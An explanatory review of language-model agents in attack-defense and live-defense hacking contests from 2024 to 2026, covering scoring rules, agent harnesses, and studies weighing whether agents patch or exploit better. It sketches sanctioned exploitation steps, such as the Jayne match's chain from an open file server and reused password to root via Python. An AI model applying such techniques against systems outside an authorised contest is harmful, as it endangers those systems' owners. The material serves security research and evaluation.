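# Language-model agents in live attack-defense hacking contests, 2024 to 2026

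## How attack-defense contests work and which agents have entered them

An attack-defense contest is a hacking competition in which every team runs the same deliberately flawed programs on its own machine, breaks into the other teams' copies, and repairs its own. It is a type of capture the flag (CTF) competition, named after the secret strings of text (flags) that competitors steal to prove a break-in. The best-known attack-defense contest is the final held each August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas whose CTF dates back to 1996. Since early 2025, software agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have also entered these contests and some closely related ones.

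Finding a flaw takes much the same skill whether the goal is to exploit it or repair it, so a cheap, fast agent could help attackers, defenders or both. An attack-defense contest is one of the few settings in which an agent has to attack and defend at the same time, under a time limit and against opponents who react. The results may therefore show which job agents do better, though the answer depends heavily on how the organizers award points.

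### The rules, step by step

A player on the team that finished eighth at the 2025 DEF CON finals describes the format in SRLabs' *Competing at the DEF CON CTF Finals 2025* (2025). Each team gets a virtual machine that hosts several vulnerable services, which are programs that answer requests over a network. One service at the 2025 finals was a jukebox that accepted uploaded songs, and a malicious song could take over a device that listened to it. All teams run identical copies of each service, so a team that finds a flaw in its own jukebox can write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to break into other teams' jukeboxes, and a patch, which closes the flaw in its own.

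The organizers divide play into fixed-length rounds called ticks. In each tick, they place a new flag in every service of every team. A team that breaks into an opponent's service copies the flag and submits it for points. Because the flags keep changing, one working exploit earns points in every tick until the victim fixes the vulnerability. Teams automated these repeated attacks and flag submissions long before language models were useful for them. SRLabs' player describes a script that ran the team's exploits against all opponents each tick and submitted the flags it captured.

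Meanwhile, the organizers' software checks that each service still works. Without this check, the best defense would be to switch everything off. In the usual scoring scheme, as SRLabs describes it, a team earns points for capturing flags, for defending its services, and for keeping them fully operational (the availability score).

Organizers can change the scoring rules, and at DEF CON they have. *A New Order for a New Era*, by Order of the Overflow, the group that ran the 2018 finals, contains the rules for that contest. Attack points made up 40% of the total, defense points 40%, and separate ranking challenges 20%. A team got one attack point for each stolen flag. For each of its services, it got one defense point per tick in which another team's copy was exploited but its own was not. The organizers then scaled each kind of point against the best performer's total, so a team with half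 as many attack points as the top attacker would receive 20 of the possible 40.

Those rules gave no points for uptime. The organizers ran the service machines, and teams submitted patches for testing. The organizers rejected patches that broke the service and reversed any that failed the tests after installation. They also limited which files a team could change, and by how many bytes, to stop "superman defenses", generic shields that block attacks without repairing the actual flaw. A careless patch wastes a team's time under these rules, but loses it points under the usual scheme. That difference matters for agents, which can produce many patches quickly and may not test them well.

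Teams also copy each other's exploits and patches. An exploit reaches its target over the network, so a target that records its traffic can copy it. SRLabs' player says that his team didn't know enough about audio modulation to attack the first stage of the jukebox quickly, so it replayed an exploit it had captured to collect flags, as many other teams did. The second stage was harder to copy, but the team worked out the logic of a rival's attack and built its own. At DEF CON, every team can also see and copy the other teams' patches, and some teams have hidden back doors in theirs to catch those who copy them. Because teams can reuse each other's exploits, the number of flags a team captures is a poor measure of how many flaws it discovered.

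Twelve teams qualified for the finals in 2025, and SRLabs' player describes 30 or more people playing together on one team. The game network was open for seven hours on each of the first two days and two hours on the last, and teams prepared exploits and patches overnight. CTFtime (2025), a site that records contest standings, lists the winner with 976,068 points and the twelfth-placed team with 270,525.

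### A small contest in numbers

In an invented example, four teams, North, South, East and West, each run two services, a web shop and a file store. A captured flag is worth 10 points. Each service that passes the organizers' check earns its owner 10 points per tick, plus 5 more if nobody breaks into it. A service that fails the check earns nothing, even if nobody breaks into it.

| Tick | What happens | North | South | East | West |
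|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody has an exploit | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | North finds a flaw in the shop, patches its own copy and robs the other three | 60 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | South installs a patch that closes the hole and also breaks the checkout page | 50 | 15 | 25 | 25 |
| 4 | South corrects its patch | 50 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | | 190 | 100 | 105 | 105 |

In the second tick, North uses its exploit to capture one flag from each opponent and scores 30 points. In the third tick, South's patch blocks the exploit but also stops its shop from selling anything, so the shop fails the check and scores nothing. South would have done better that tick by leaving the hole open. After four ticks, it is 5 points behind East and West, which have done no work on the flaw. South draws level with them in the fifth tick and gains 5 points on them each tick after that, so the patch is worthwhile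 only if the contest lasts long enough.

North lost 10 points a tick once the broken patch put South's flag out of reach. South also lost 10 by breaking its shop, so the gap between the two in the third tick was 35 points, the same as in the second. Under the 2018 DEF CON rules, the organizers would have rejected the patch, and South would have carried on with an open hole and a working shop. Knowing that an agent patched a flaw is therefore not enough to tell whether it gained by doing so. That depends on whether the service still ran, how the organizers scored it, and how many ticks were left.

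### Contests with and without a live opponent

In a king-of-the-hill contest, teams fight for control of one shared target and score for as long as they hold it, so a team that gets in has to keep its rivals out. DEF CON's organizers use the same name for a contest in which teams submit solutions to a task and the organizers rank the solutions each round. SRLabs gives the example of writing the shortest program that reads a flag, with more bytes forbidden each round. In the 2018 rules, the best solution earned 10 points per tick and the fifth best earned 1. The scores are relative, but teams don't have to attack each other. Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, also uses the name broadly, for any challenge that organizers evaluate repeatedly during the game. Here, it means the fight over a shared target.

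In a live defense contest, the teams only defend. The main example is the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (CCDC), in which American student teams keep a vulnerable network running while the organizers' red team of security professionals tries to break in. Students must also complete injects, which are business tasks that arrive during play and count toward the score. Alex Levinson, one of the red team's leaders at the 2026 national final, said in The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) that defenders lose points whenever his team gets into a machine and steals data, and that his team is supposed to bring custom malware the students have never seen.

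A jeopardy contest, named after the American quiz show, has a fixed set of puzzles. Each puzzle hides a flag, and a team scores points by finding it. Nobody attacks the team's own machines, and the puzzle does not change after a failed attempt, so an agent can try a hundred wrong approaches and lose only time and computing budget.

In attack-defense, king-of-the-hill and live defense contests, opponents can exploit an agent's mistakes. If the agent leaves a password unchanged, an intruder can use it, and after the agent closes one route, the intruder looks for another. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, entered Claude in seven competitions in the first half of 2025. It reported that attackers responded to Claude's actions in the two CCDC events, while the other five competitions had a static set of challenges.

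Jeopardy results also distinguish competitors much less well than they used to. In spring 2025 Claude finished in the top 3% at picoCTF, a contest aimed at high-school students, but solved nothing at PlaidCTF or in the DEF CON qualifier, which are among the hardest contests. A year later Debono, of the security firm OtterSec, argued that AI solves most jeopardy challenges at the first attempt and that the rankings increasingly measure who can spend the most on models. OtterSec has a stake in this argument because it sponsors contests and has put up $100,000 for new formats, but there is also outside evidence for it. Shapira (2026) reports in *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* that at BSidesSF 2026 the team Veria Labs solved all 52 challenges with a system of several competing models and took first place among 688 teams. Fifteen other teams also reached the maximum score.

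Debono does not think a switch to attack-defense settles the matter, because a team needs a handful of people to be competitive and early leads can be hard to overturn. He says a good deal also depends on preparation, including who hides exploits best, who copies them fastest, and how much the rules let a defender change. He expects AI to speed up this work as well. An agent's place in an attack-defense ranking would then partly reflect the tools its team had built beforehand, as a human team's does.

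### Agents, harnesses and human help

A language model produces text and cannot run a command by itself. An agent is a model together with a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, regard this loop as the turning point for CTFs. Earlier models could do little with a compiled program, which is not readable text. Once a harness let them run a debugger and read the errors, they could try again after a wrong first guess.

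Shapira, a mobile security researcher who plays in CTFs himself, describes contest harnesses in which one agent plans, others carry out the plan in isolated environments, and another checks whether a claimed success is real. That check guards against a common failure, in which the model treats a plausible explanation as proven. A record of confirmed findings and failed ideas keeps the agents from repeating work. The harness has more to do in an attack-defense contest than in a puzzle contest, where the agent can stop once it has the flag. An attack-defense agent must install its patch, confirm that the service still works, watch for new attacks and fire its exploits again next tick.

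Changing the harness can affect results about as much as changing the model. Shapira cites an April 2026 benchmark in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 52% of 200 challenges in an environment with a rich set of security tools and 42.5% in a plainer one. Anthropic also found at picoCTF that Claude progressed most slowly when a researcher typed challenges into the ordinary chat window, and did far better with access to Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools. A poor contest result may therefore be due to the harness rather than the model, and a single entry is rarely enough to tell which.

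Human help varies just as much. In an autonomous team, agents act with little human help once play begins. At the Hack The Box AI vs Human contest in March 2025, the Anthropic researcher responsible for Claude started it 32 minutes late because he was moving house, then went back to moving while Claude read the puzzles and submitted flags. An AI-assisted team is a human team that directs agents and can choose which problems to hand over and when to step in. The boundary between the two is not sharp. At DEF CON in 2025, the team Blue Water ran an agent in the background during one-on-one puzzle races while its player worked on the same puzzle by hand. In one race, the agent solved the puzzle and submitted the flag while the player was still working. The agent acted alone in that race, but the team was AI-assisted because people had chosen to run the agent and would have kept playing if it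 had failed.

Automated systems competed in this format before language models could. In August 2016 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge, in which seven systems attacked one another's programs and repaired their own without human operators. They relied on program analysis and mass testing with generated inputs, and could lose points if a repair broke the program it was meant to protect. A system named Mayhem won the $2 million first prize.

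### The entries from 2024 to 2026

Most of the known entries come from live defense contests. Anthropic entered Claude in two western regional CCDC events in 2025. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026) reports that two Anthropic research fellows fielded a defending team of 30 to 40 Claude agents in the 2026 regional final. qweary was on the red team and attacked with a swarm of agents called Swarnam. *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (qweary, 2026) describes the national final a month later, in which qweary also took part. An all-Claude team competed there as Team 11 alongside the ten best student teams in the country.

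The main source on attack-defense proper is *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), a study of 23 short matches. In a smaller case, a player at the 2025 DEF CON finals solved an attack-defense challenge with the help of a model.

In July 2026, a widely reported "AI hacker" developed with the Korean university KAIST competed in the final of Codegate, a hacking contest in Seoul, but the final was a jeopardy contest rather than an attack-defense one. Codegate is billed in Korean as an international hacking *defense* contest, and The Korea Times (2026) described the agent as hunting for flaws and patches at the same time, which sounds like attack-defense. However, that article carries a notice that generative AI helped to write it. 정 (2026), in *국제해킹방어대회 '코드게이트', 23일 코엑스서 개최*, explains that competitors solve problems to obtain flags and that the agent and the humans would face the same problems. 김 (2026),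 reporting from the hall in *KAIST AI해커 7위...수시로 순위 변경*, adds that a security firm wrote all the problems and that each problem lost value as more teams solved it. Neither reporter mentions teams attacking each other or repairing services.

김 writes that the agent worked without human intervention in a field of 21. An hour into the 24-hour final it was 18th with 750 points, and by two in the afternoon it was 7th, after briefly ranking higher. 유 (2026) reported the next day, in *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*, that it finished 18th. Claude had followed a similar course in a contest run by Airbnb in June 2025, where it solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and reached 4th place, then solved only two more in two days and came 39th. An agent that solves the easier challenges early and then stalls would produce both records, though the scoreboard alone cannot prove that this happened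 in Seoul. The human teams in Seoul also used AI, and 유 writes that the way teams combined several models decided who won. The agent was therefore competing alone against people who had agents too.

The table has the attack-defense and live defense entries, together with two puzzle entries that are easily mistaken for them.

| Date | Event | Format | Agent's role | Human help | Result | Who reports it |
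|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 February 2025 | Western regional CCDC, qualifier | Live defense | Claude defends a network | Anthropic staff provide tools and prompts | 10th of 28; the red team attacked Claude less aggressively than the human teams | Anthropic |
| 28 March 2025 | Western regional CCDC, final | Live defense | Claude defends a network | Anthropic staff provide tools and prompts | 6th of 9 | Anthropic |
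| August 2025 | DEF CON finals | Attack-defense | A model works on one challenge | A player directs it | Challenge solved | A player's own account, to which Debono refers |
| August 2025 | DEF CON finals, LiveCTF tournament | One-on-one puzzle races | Blue Water's agent solves puzzles | A player starts it and works alongside | Agent solved 3 challenges in 5 matches; the team won the tournament | SRLabs |
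| 2025 | 23 short matches | Attack-defense | Agents attack and defend | Autonomous | Agents patched more often than they gained initial access | *Cybersecurity AI* |
| 27–28 March 2026 | Western regional CCDC, final | Live defense | 30 to 40 Claude agents defend | Two Anthropic research fellows field the team | Scored and ranked by the same rules as the student teams | qweary |
| 27–28 March 2026 | Same event, red team | Live defense | Swarnam attacks | qweary directs it | No rank of its own | qweary |
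| April 2026 | National CCDC, final | Live defense | Claude agents defend | Anthropic fields the team | Competed as Team 11 beside ten student teams | qweary |
| April 2026 | Same event, red team | Live defense | Swarnam attacks | qweary directs it | No rank of its own | qweary |
| 23–24 July 2026 | Codegate final | Jeopardy | KAIST's agent solves puzzles | None during play | 18th of 21 | 유; field size from 김 |

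Much of this information comes from people who were involved in the entries they describe. Anthropic reports on its own model, and qweary reports on qweary's own swarm. SRLabs' player was on a rival team and had no reason to flatter Blue Water. The organizers streamed the matches, so anyone can check his account of them.

The earliest known entry dates from February 2025, and there is no published score for an agent in a king-of-the-hill contest. Other agents may have played, since teams don't have to publish what they used. It is unknown whether agents have competed in contests between national teams or in FAUST CTF, ENOWARS and saarCTF, which are attack-defense contests organized by German university teams. Macaulay and colleagues mention a major European competition in October 2025, without giving its name or format, at which players used AI openly and at least one team reportedly spent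 about $8,000 on model credits.

The most important gap in the evidence is what agents did in the DEF CON final of August 2026. *韓 화이트해커, 데프콘 CTF 34에서 2위·3위 달성…2022년 이후 최고 성적 기록* reports that the organizers penalized solving by AI alone in the May qualifier, then allowed unrestricted AI use in the final, which was attack-defense. CloudLabs UFSCar's *DEF CON Quals 2026* (2026) confirms that the qualifier was in jeopardy format, with some ranking-based king-of-the-hill challenges. Twelve of 686 teams reached the final. According to Georgia Tech, which had nine members on the winning team, Blue Water won with 578,103 points and the runner-up had 454,797. Neither the Korean report nor Georgia Tech describes what any agent did. Given the rules and what Blue Water had done the year before, it would be surprising if the leading teams had not used agents, but the scores don't indicate whether those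 agents mostly wrote exploits or patches.

Two other events in 2026 involved agents but did not set them against live opponents. The iCTF, which students have played since 2001, was historically an attack-defense contest, but according to Shellphish and NSF ACTION Institute's *The 2026 iCTF Competition* (2026), it has used a jeopardy format since 2023. In March 2026 its organizers introduced "agentic challenges", puzzles about agents that made up 16 of the 39 in the high-school division. Agents apparently did not compete, since the ACTION Institute (2026) lists only school and university teams among the winners. AI Village's *HalCTF*, held at DEF CON in August, was for autonomous agents only, and they attacked challenges prepared by the organizers rather than one another.

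This limited record of contests has led to three answers to the question of whether agents are better at patching or exploiting under time pressure. The first is that they are better at patching, based mainly on the match counts in *Cybersecurity AI*. The second is Anthropic's, which expects AI to help attackers more, at least in the near term, because agents automate simple break-ins well and an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. The third is that agents patch more readily than they break in, but lose this advantage when the patched service must also stay up.

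## The view that agents patch better than they break in

For *Cybersecurity AI*, Francesco Balassone and colleagues ran 23 matches between teams of agents. In 54.3% of the 46 team entries, the defending agent patched at least one flaw on its own machine. In 28.3%, the attacking agent gained initial access to the opponent's machine. Two of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that develops CAI, the harness that ran the agents. The paper ends by recommending CAI to defenders. The researchers' own conclusion is more cautious than this view, because the defenders' lead disappears under their stricter measures of defense.

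### How the matches worked

The matches took place on Cyber Mayhem, an attack-defense game on the training platform Hack The Box. Two teams received identical Linux machines, which the platform drew at random from its pool. Each team ran an attacking agent and a defending agent at the same time. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, so differences between models could not explain a gap between attack and defense.

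A match lasted 15 minutes. The attacking agent received the address of the opponent's machine and instructions to get in, find the user flag, gain administrator rights and then find the root flag. It was not allowed to guess passwords by brute force, flood the services with traffic or destroy system files. The defending agent received the administrator password for its own machine and instructions to patch flaws, look for intruders and back up every file before changing it. It had to keep the services running and was not allowed to change passwords, block all incoming connections or touch the flags.

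A user flag was worth 100 points and a root flag 200, so a team could earn at most 300 points by attacking. The platform also checked the services throughout the match and awarded up to 100 points for availability at each of two moments, for a maximum of 200. Two teams that did nothing on a stable machine would therefore draw 200–200.

Balassone and colleagues then reviewed the agents' logs. For each entry, they noted whether the defender had identified a flaw, whether it had patched at least one, and whether the attacker had opened a shell, logged in or run code on the other machine. Model fees for all 23 matches totaled $194. The experiment ended when Hack The Box closed the platform on 25 June 2025.

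### What the agents achieved

| Outcome | Team entries, out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Defender identified a flaw | 28 | 60.9% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Attacker gained initial access | 13 | 28.3% |
| Attacker captured the user flag | 6 | 13.0% |
| Attacker captured the root flag | 1 | 2.2% |

The researchers compared patching with initial access using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two true rates were equal. That probability was about 2% (p = 0.0193), assuming the 46 entries are independent.

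The match table also supports this view. In 17 entries, a team patched a flaw but failed to break in, compared with only 5 in which a team broke in without patching anything. Of the 28 defenders that identified a flaw, 25 went on to patch one. By contrast, more than half of the attackers that gained a foothold never captured a flag, and only one of the six that captured a user flag went on to capture the root flag. Balassone and colleagues attribute this partly to the time limit, because an attack with several steps takes longer than a single repair. On the machine Jaeden, an attacker found possible routes to administrator rights but captured nothing.

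The whole lead, however, comes from Circus, Illogical, Juggler and Opera, the four machines that appear twice in the results table. The researchers report 20 different machines and three repeats, but their table lists 19 machines and four repeats. The eight matches on the repeated machines account for 14 of the 25 patches and only 2 of the 13 break-ins. In the other 15 matches, agents patched 11 times and broke in 11 times. Counting only the first match on each machine leaves 18 patches and 13 break-ins in 38 entries. That lead is much smaller, and a different selection of machines could have changed it considerably.

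Few of these successes affected who won. Twelve matches were draws, nine of them 200–200 with no flag captured. The researchers credit captured flags with 3 of the 11 decisive wins. In two of those, on Workspace and Envy, both teams captured a user flag, so the flag points cancelled out and availability decided each match. Flags decided only the match on Jayne. If every foothold had led to at least a user flag, there would have been 15 decisive matches instead of 11.

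A later version of *Cybersecurity AI*, formatted for the AAAI 2026 conference, has the same headline rates and p-value, but some smaller figures differ. It gives the user-flag rate as 15.2%, or seven captures, although the original match table lists six and the confidence interval in both versions fits six. It also swaps the two teams' patch totals. It reports a 75% success rate over four attempts to gain administrator rights, but states elsewhere that only one team succeeded. None of this affects the main comparison. The later version is also worded considerably more boldly. It says that it refutes claims that AI favors attackers, while the first version offers "a counterpoint" to them.

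### Two matches in detail

In the first match on Opera, for example, Team 1's defender quickly patched three flaws. It found a network service running a script in debugging mode, which would have let an outsider run commands. It saved a copy of the script, removed the debugging option and restarted the service. It then found a web page that inserted a visitor's email address directly into a template, the file from which the site builds its pages. An attacker could type instructions to the server in place of an address, which is called template injection. The agent rewrote the page so that the server would treat the address as plain text. The third flaw let visitors call any function on the server, and the agent limited them to three date and time functions. Team 2's attacker tried to exploit all three flaws and failed.

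Meanwhile, Team 1's attacker used the template injection against Team 2, whose defender found the flaw too late. In the published log excerpt, the attacker reads a list of user accounts, but its attempts to run commands fail. The researchers counted this as initial access, though it seems to fall short of their definition. The match still ended 200–200, so Team 1's quick patching gave it no advantage in the score.

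On Jayne, the attack succeeded completely. Team 1's attacker scanned the opponent's machine and found a file server, a remote login service and a website. The file server let anyone in without a password. The agent downloaded a command history from it, a record of what a user had typed. The history contained a database username and password, which also worked for remote login. The agent logged in and read the user flag.

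It then looked for programs that run with the administrator's rights no matter who starts them. One was Python, a programming language that can run any command, so one line of Python was enough to read the root flag. According to the log, the agent found this opening 17 seconds after it started looking. Team 1 won by 350 points to 100, with 300 points for flags and 50 for availability. Team 2's defender had identified a flaw but patched nothing, and all 100 of its team's points came from availability.

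### Results by type of flaw

Balassone and colleagues also sorted the machines by type of weakness. One machine can have several, so the categories overlap.

| Type of weakness | Machines | Initial access | Defender identified a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor checking of user input | 15 | 12 of 30 (40%) | 22 of 30 (73%) |
| Command injection | 8 | 8 of 16 (50%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |
| Badly protected credentials | 6 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
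| Unsafe file upload | 4 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| SQL injection | 2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |

A command injection inserts system commands into a program's input, and an SQL injection inserts database queries. The researchers conclude that agents attack well through poorly checked input but badly through databases, and that defenders do best against familiar flaws such as SQL injection and unsafe uploads. They call the analysis exploratory, and the categories at the bottom of the table are very small.

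The study's table also doesn't match its appendix. The appendix lists an SQL injection weakness only for the machine Police, where neither defender identified anything. The table's four detections of SQL injection may come from the two matches on Circus, where the appendix lists it as a method of attack but not as a weakness. The appendix also lists unsafe upload for Workspace, where both teams gained initial access, so the table should show at least two successes for unsafe upload instead of one. Until someone reconciles the table with the appendix, it is weak evidence that agents defend better against particular kinds of flaw.

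### Recognizing flaws and constructing attacks

Balassone and colleagues argue that the overall gap arises because language models are better at recognition than at invention. A model's attention mechanism relates each part of a text to the other parts, which helps it notice when code departs from a familiar pattern. This helps a defender directly, because training data contains many known flaws and their standard repairs. An attacker, they argue, needs unusual sequences of steps, but models are trained to predict likely ones, and fine-tuning suppresses rare outputs further. They add that models tend to do better as critics of existing work than in other roles. The later version of the paper lists this explanation among its three main findings as "Architecture favors defense".

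The experiment did not isolate this cause. All the agents ran on one model and one harness, and the researchers ran no test that changed only how familiar a flaw was. They recorded whether defenders had identified a flaw, but not whether attackers had. When an attack failed, they could not always tell whether the agent had missed the flaw, made a mistake in the exploit, been blocked by a patch or done nothing.

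Some of the gap came from a problem with the version of CAI used in these matches, not from how language models work. It had trouble with netcat, a common tool for opening a shell on a remote machine, and people had to steer the agents toward other methods. This held back attackers in particular. The developers say they have since fixed the problem.

The matches also fit the explanation poorly. The attack on Jayne relied almost entirely on recognizing familiar weaknesses: an exposed command history, a reused password and a well-known misuse of Python. On Opera, the defender had to write new code. SQL injection is among the most thoroughly documented flaws, so a model that is good at familiar patterns should be able to exploit it as well as spot it, yet attackers reportedly never succeeded with it. They succeeded in 2 of 3 attempts with template injection, although the researchers describe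 it as the more novel type.

A direct test would ask one agent to identify, exploit and repair flaws, with the same source code and access for each task. Some flaws would be well known and others new. Matches between different models would help show whether the lead is specific to Claude Sonnet 4. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025), which also uses CAI, includes 20-minute matches on ten machines between a model called alias1 and two rivals, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. It reports scores and wins, ties and losses, which are useful for ranking models but do not separate skill at patching from skill at breaking in.

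### Whether the two tasks are equally hard

The main objection to the 54% and 28% figures is that they measure achievements of different difficulty. A defender succeeded if it patched any flaw on the machine, even one that no attacker would have found. An attacker had to find a flaw it could reach from outside and exploit it. The researchers took the patches from the agents' logs, and Hack The Box did not supply a list of the real flaws on each machine, so nobody could check how much of the danger a patch removed.

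The match table gives some reason to doubt that patching did much to keep attackers out. They got into 8 of the 25 machines (32%) on which the defender patched something, and 5 of the 21 (24%) on which it patched nothing. Patching may still have helped. Some attackers got in before the patch, and a machine with obvious flaws is easier both to patch and to attack, which would hide some of the benefit.

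Balassone and colleagues reply that both roles worked on the same targets at the same time, without the long patching delays found in real organizations. In their view, this isolates how hard each role is. The design does rule out that defenders had easier machines or more time. But it doesn't make one patch equivalent to one foothold, and the defender also started with an administrator password that the attacker lacked.

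Success could reasonably be defined differently for either side. Comparing patches with user flags would widen the defenders' lead to 54% against 13%, while counting only patches that stop a working exploit would presumably narrow it. The firmest conclusion from the 23 matches is therefore only that, in 15 minutes and with this model and harness, a defender that already controlled a machine was more likely to fix something on it than an attacker was to get in from outside.

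### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

Two larger competitions give this view some support, though neither had a live opponent. The first is DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a successor to its 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven autonomous systems spent about 143 hours looking for flaws in 53 challenges adapted from open-source software. The systems combined language models with traditional analysis tools. For each flaw, a system could submit a patch, an input that made the program crash or misbehave, or both.

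*Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Carney) reports that the systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77%) and patched 43 (61%), in an average of 45 minutes. In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 22 of 59 and patched 15, in an average of two hours. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the competition based on its database and the finalists' code, counts 63 planted flaws in the scored challenges.

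These results are good evidence that agents can repair large, real programs without human help. They also include a better example of recognition than any in the 23 matches. In shadowsocks, a program for bypassing internet censorship, the organizers had planted the same kind of memory error in five places in one long function. Three systems patched errors they had not been able to trigger, and Zhang and colleagues think some had recognized the repeated pattern and fixed every instance together. Simpler agents likewise did best on textbook flaws with well-known repairs.

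The competition does not show that agents patch better than they break in. It did not require systems to turn a crash, which is only the beginning of a break-in, into control of a machine. To the extent that the two counts are comparable, they support the opposite view. The systems found more flaws than they patched, even though a patch earned 3 to 6 points and an input that triggered a flaw earned only 1 or 2. This is partly because four of the seven systems attempted a patch only after they had a triggering input.

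A patch can also pass every automatic test and still be wrong. To see which flaws an ordinary agent could handle, Zhang and colleagues gave two agents, Claude Code and a simpler patching program, the triggering input and crash report for each flaw. Experts reviewed the patches that passed the automatic checks and rejected 20 of 53 from Claude Code (38%) and 26 of 57 from the other agent (46%). Some of the rejected patches stopped an endless loop with an arbitrary limit without fixing its cause. One stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures. The 38–46% range applies only to these two agents, although Georgia Tech (2026), whose Team Atlanta won the competition, gives it for AI-generated patches in general. The more accurate finalists had error rates of 16–21%.

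No expert reviewed the patches in the 23-match study in this way. If 38–46% of its 25 patches were also wrong, about 14 to 16 sound ones would remain, only slightly more than the 13 break-ins. This is only an illustration, because many of the flaws on the Hack The Box machines were misconfigurations and web errors, which may be easier to repair correctly than memory errors in C. Still, it shows how much the lead depends on assuming that the agents' patches are correct.

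### The NeuroGrid contest

The second competition is NeuroGrid, a jeopardy contest that Hack The Box ran from 20 to 23 November 2025. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges in nine subjects. The AI teams had a higher solve rate in every subject, ranging from 1.68 times the human teams' rate in forensics to 5.15 times in secure coding. Secure coding, which generally means writing or repairing programs so that they resist attack, is the subject closest to patching.

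The AI teams' large lead in secure coding was over human teams, so it does not show that agents are better at patching than at breaking in. If human teams were especially weak at secure coding, agents could lead them by a wide margin and still find it harder than breaking in. The AI teams also had leads of four to five times in the blockchain and AI subjects, so their advantage was not confined to repair.

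Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which can also exaggerate a lead. Suppose AI teams solve one challenge at a rate of 10% against 1% for humans, and another at 60% against 50%. The ratios are 10 and 1.2, and their average is 5.6, although the AI teams are only 9 or 10 percentage points ahead on each challenge. A few challenges that almost no human team solved could therefore produce much of a fivefold lead. Hack The Box does not publish solve rates for the individual secure-coding challenges, so readers cannot tell whether this happened.

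NeuroGrid also provides little evidence about time pressure. Teams had 72 hours, and people supervised the AI teams' agents. The report gives speeds by ranking but not by subject. Among the top 5% of teams, those with AI were about four times as fast. Among all teams that solved at least one challenge, Hack The Box reports that AI teams were 43% faster, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that they were slightly slower on average.

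A second paper titled *Cybersecurity AI*, by CAI's developers, calls jeopardy contests "a solved game" and recommends a switch to attack-defense. It cites five contests, including NeuroGrid, which the developers entered with CAI. AI teams had not yet solved jeopardy at NeuroGrid, where the best of them completed 32 of the 36 challenges and three were not solved by any AI team. The best human team solved all 36.

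## The view that agents help attackers more

Anthropic drew nearly the opposite lesson from the seven contests it entered in the first half of 2025. It expects AI to make defenders' work harder in the near term, for two reasons. Models can automate simple exploits, which Anthropic concluded from watching Claude compete, and an attacker needs only one success, an old saying in computer security that Anthropic itself calls a truism. Several policy and research papers make similar forecasts, and attackers who used agents at CCDC events in 2026 reported working much faster.

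### What Anthropic saw in the contests

The best evidence of agents' speed comes from Hack The Box's AI vs Human contest, where Claude solved 19 of 20 puzzles and finished 30th of 161 teams despite starting late. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have placed 22nd if it had started on time, ahead of the seven other AI teams. For about the first 17 minutes, Claude kept pace with the fastest human team. Anthropic ran several copies of Claude on different puzzles at once, and argues that adding copies is easier than finding more human experts. That would also be true for an attacker with many targets.

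Anthropic had also seen signs outside the contests that agents help attackers more. It had banned a user with limited coding ability who was building malware with Claude. In separate research, Claude used custom tools to replicate, in a simulation, one of the costliest cyberattacks in history. Defending a network, by contrast, requires hours or days of continuous work. A model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, and Anthropic expects this limit to hold back fully automated defense.

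These contests don't allow a direct comparison, though, because Claude never attacked a live opponent. Anthropic compared short puzzles with long defensive contests, so task length differed as well as role. Solving a puzzle also doesn't test whether an exploit would work while someone is repairing the target. In the 23 matches, agents attacked machines that other agents were repairing, and they gained initial access in only 28% of entries.

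Claude was also fast only on easier problems, as its failures in the hardest contests showed. Anthropic's forecast covers only simpler exploits and leaves the longer term open. As models write more software, that software could have fewer flaws or repeat the models' typical mistakes. Models could also help translate old C and C++ programs into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors.

### One success against many

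A simple calculation illustrates the saying about attackers and defenders. Suppose a network has 20 possible ways in, and the defender has a 95% chance of closing each one. If the outcomes are independent, the defender has only about a 36% chance of closing all 20 (0.95^20). An attacker who makes 50 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has about a 92% chance of getting in at least once. Cheap agents help this attacker even if they are no better than a person at any single attempt, because they let the attacker make more attempts for the same money.

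However, an agent's attempts are not independent, because a model that misses a flaw once will often miss it again for the same reason. Claude stalled at the Airbnb contest after a fast first hour and failed at PlaidCTF despite many attempts, and both results fit this pattern. Repetition therefore helps most when the target is already within the agent's ability or when the attacker can move on to a different one.

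An attacker also usually has to succeed at several steps, such as getting in, gaining further rights and then finding something worth stealing. If an attack has four steps and each works half the time, it succeeds in only about 6% of cases, and the defender can stop it at any step. Most footholds in the 23 matches also led to no flag.

Contest scoring reduces the asymmetry further. In the invented contest between North, South, East and West, a team that loses a flag still earns 25 of its 30 points for that tick. A company can't undo the theft of its customer records, so contests may understate how much a single successful attack matters elsewhere.

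### The argument beyond contests

Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, give the fullest version of the argument. They reviewed research and reports of attacks, and predict that AI will help attackers more in the short term. Balassone and colleagues cite two references for this position, but the second is a web page that summarizes the first.

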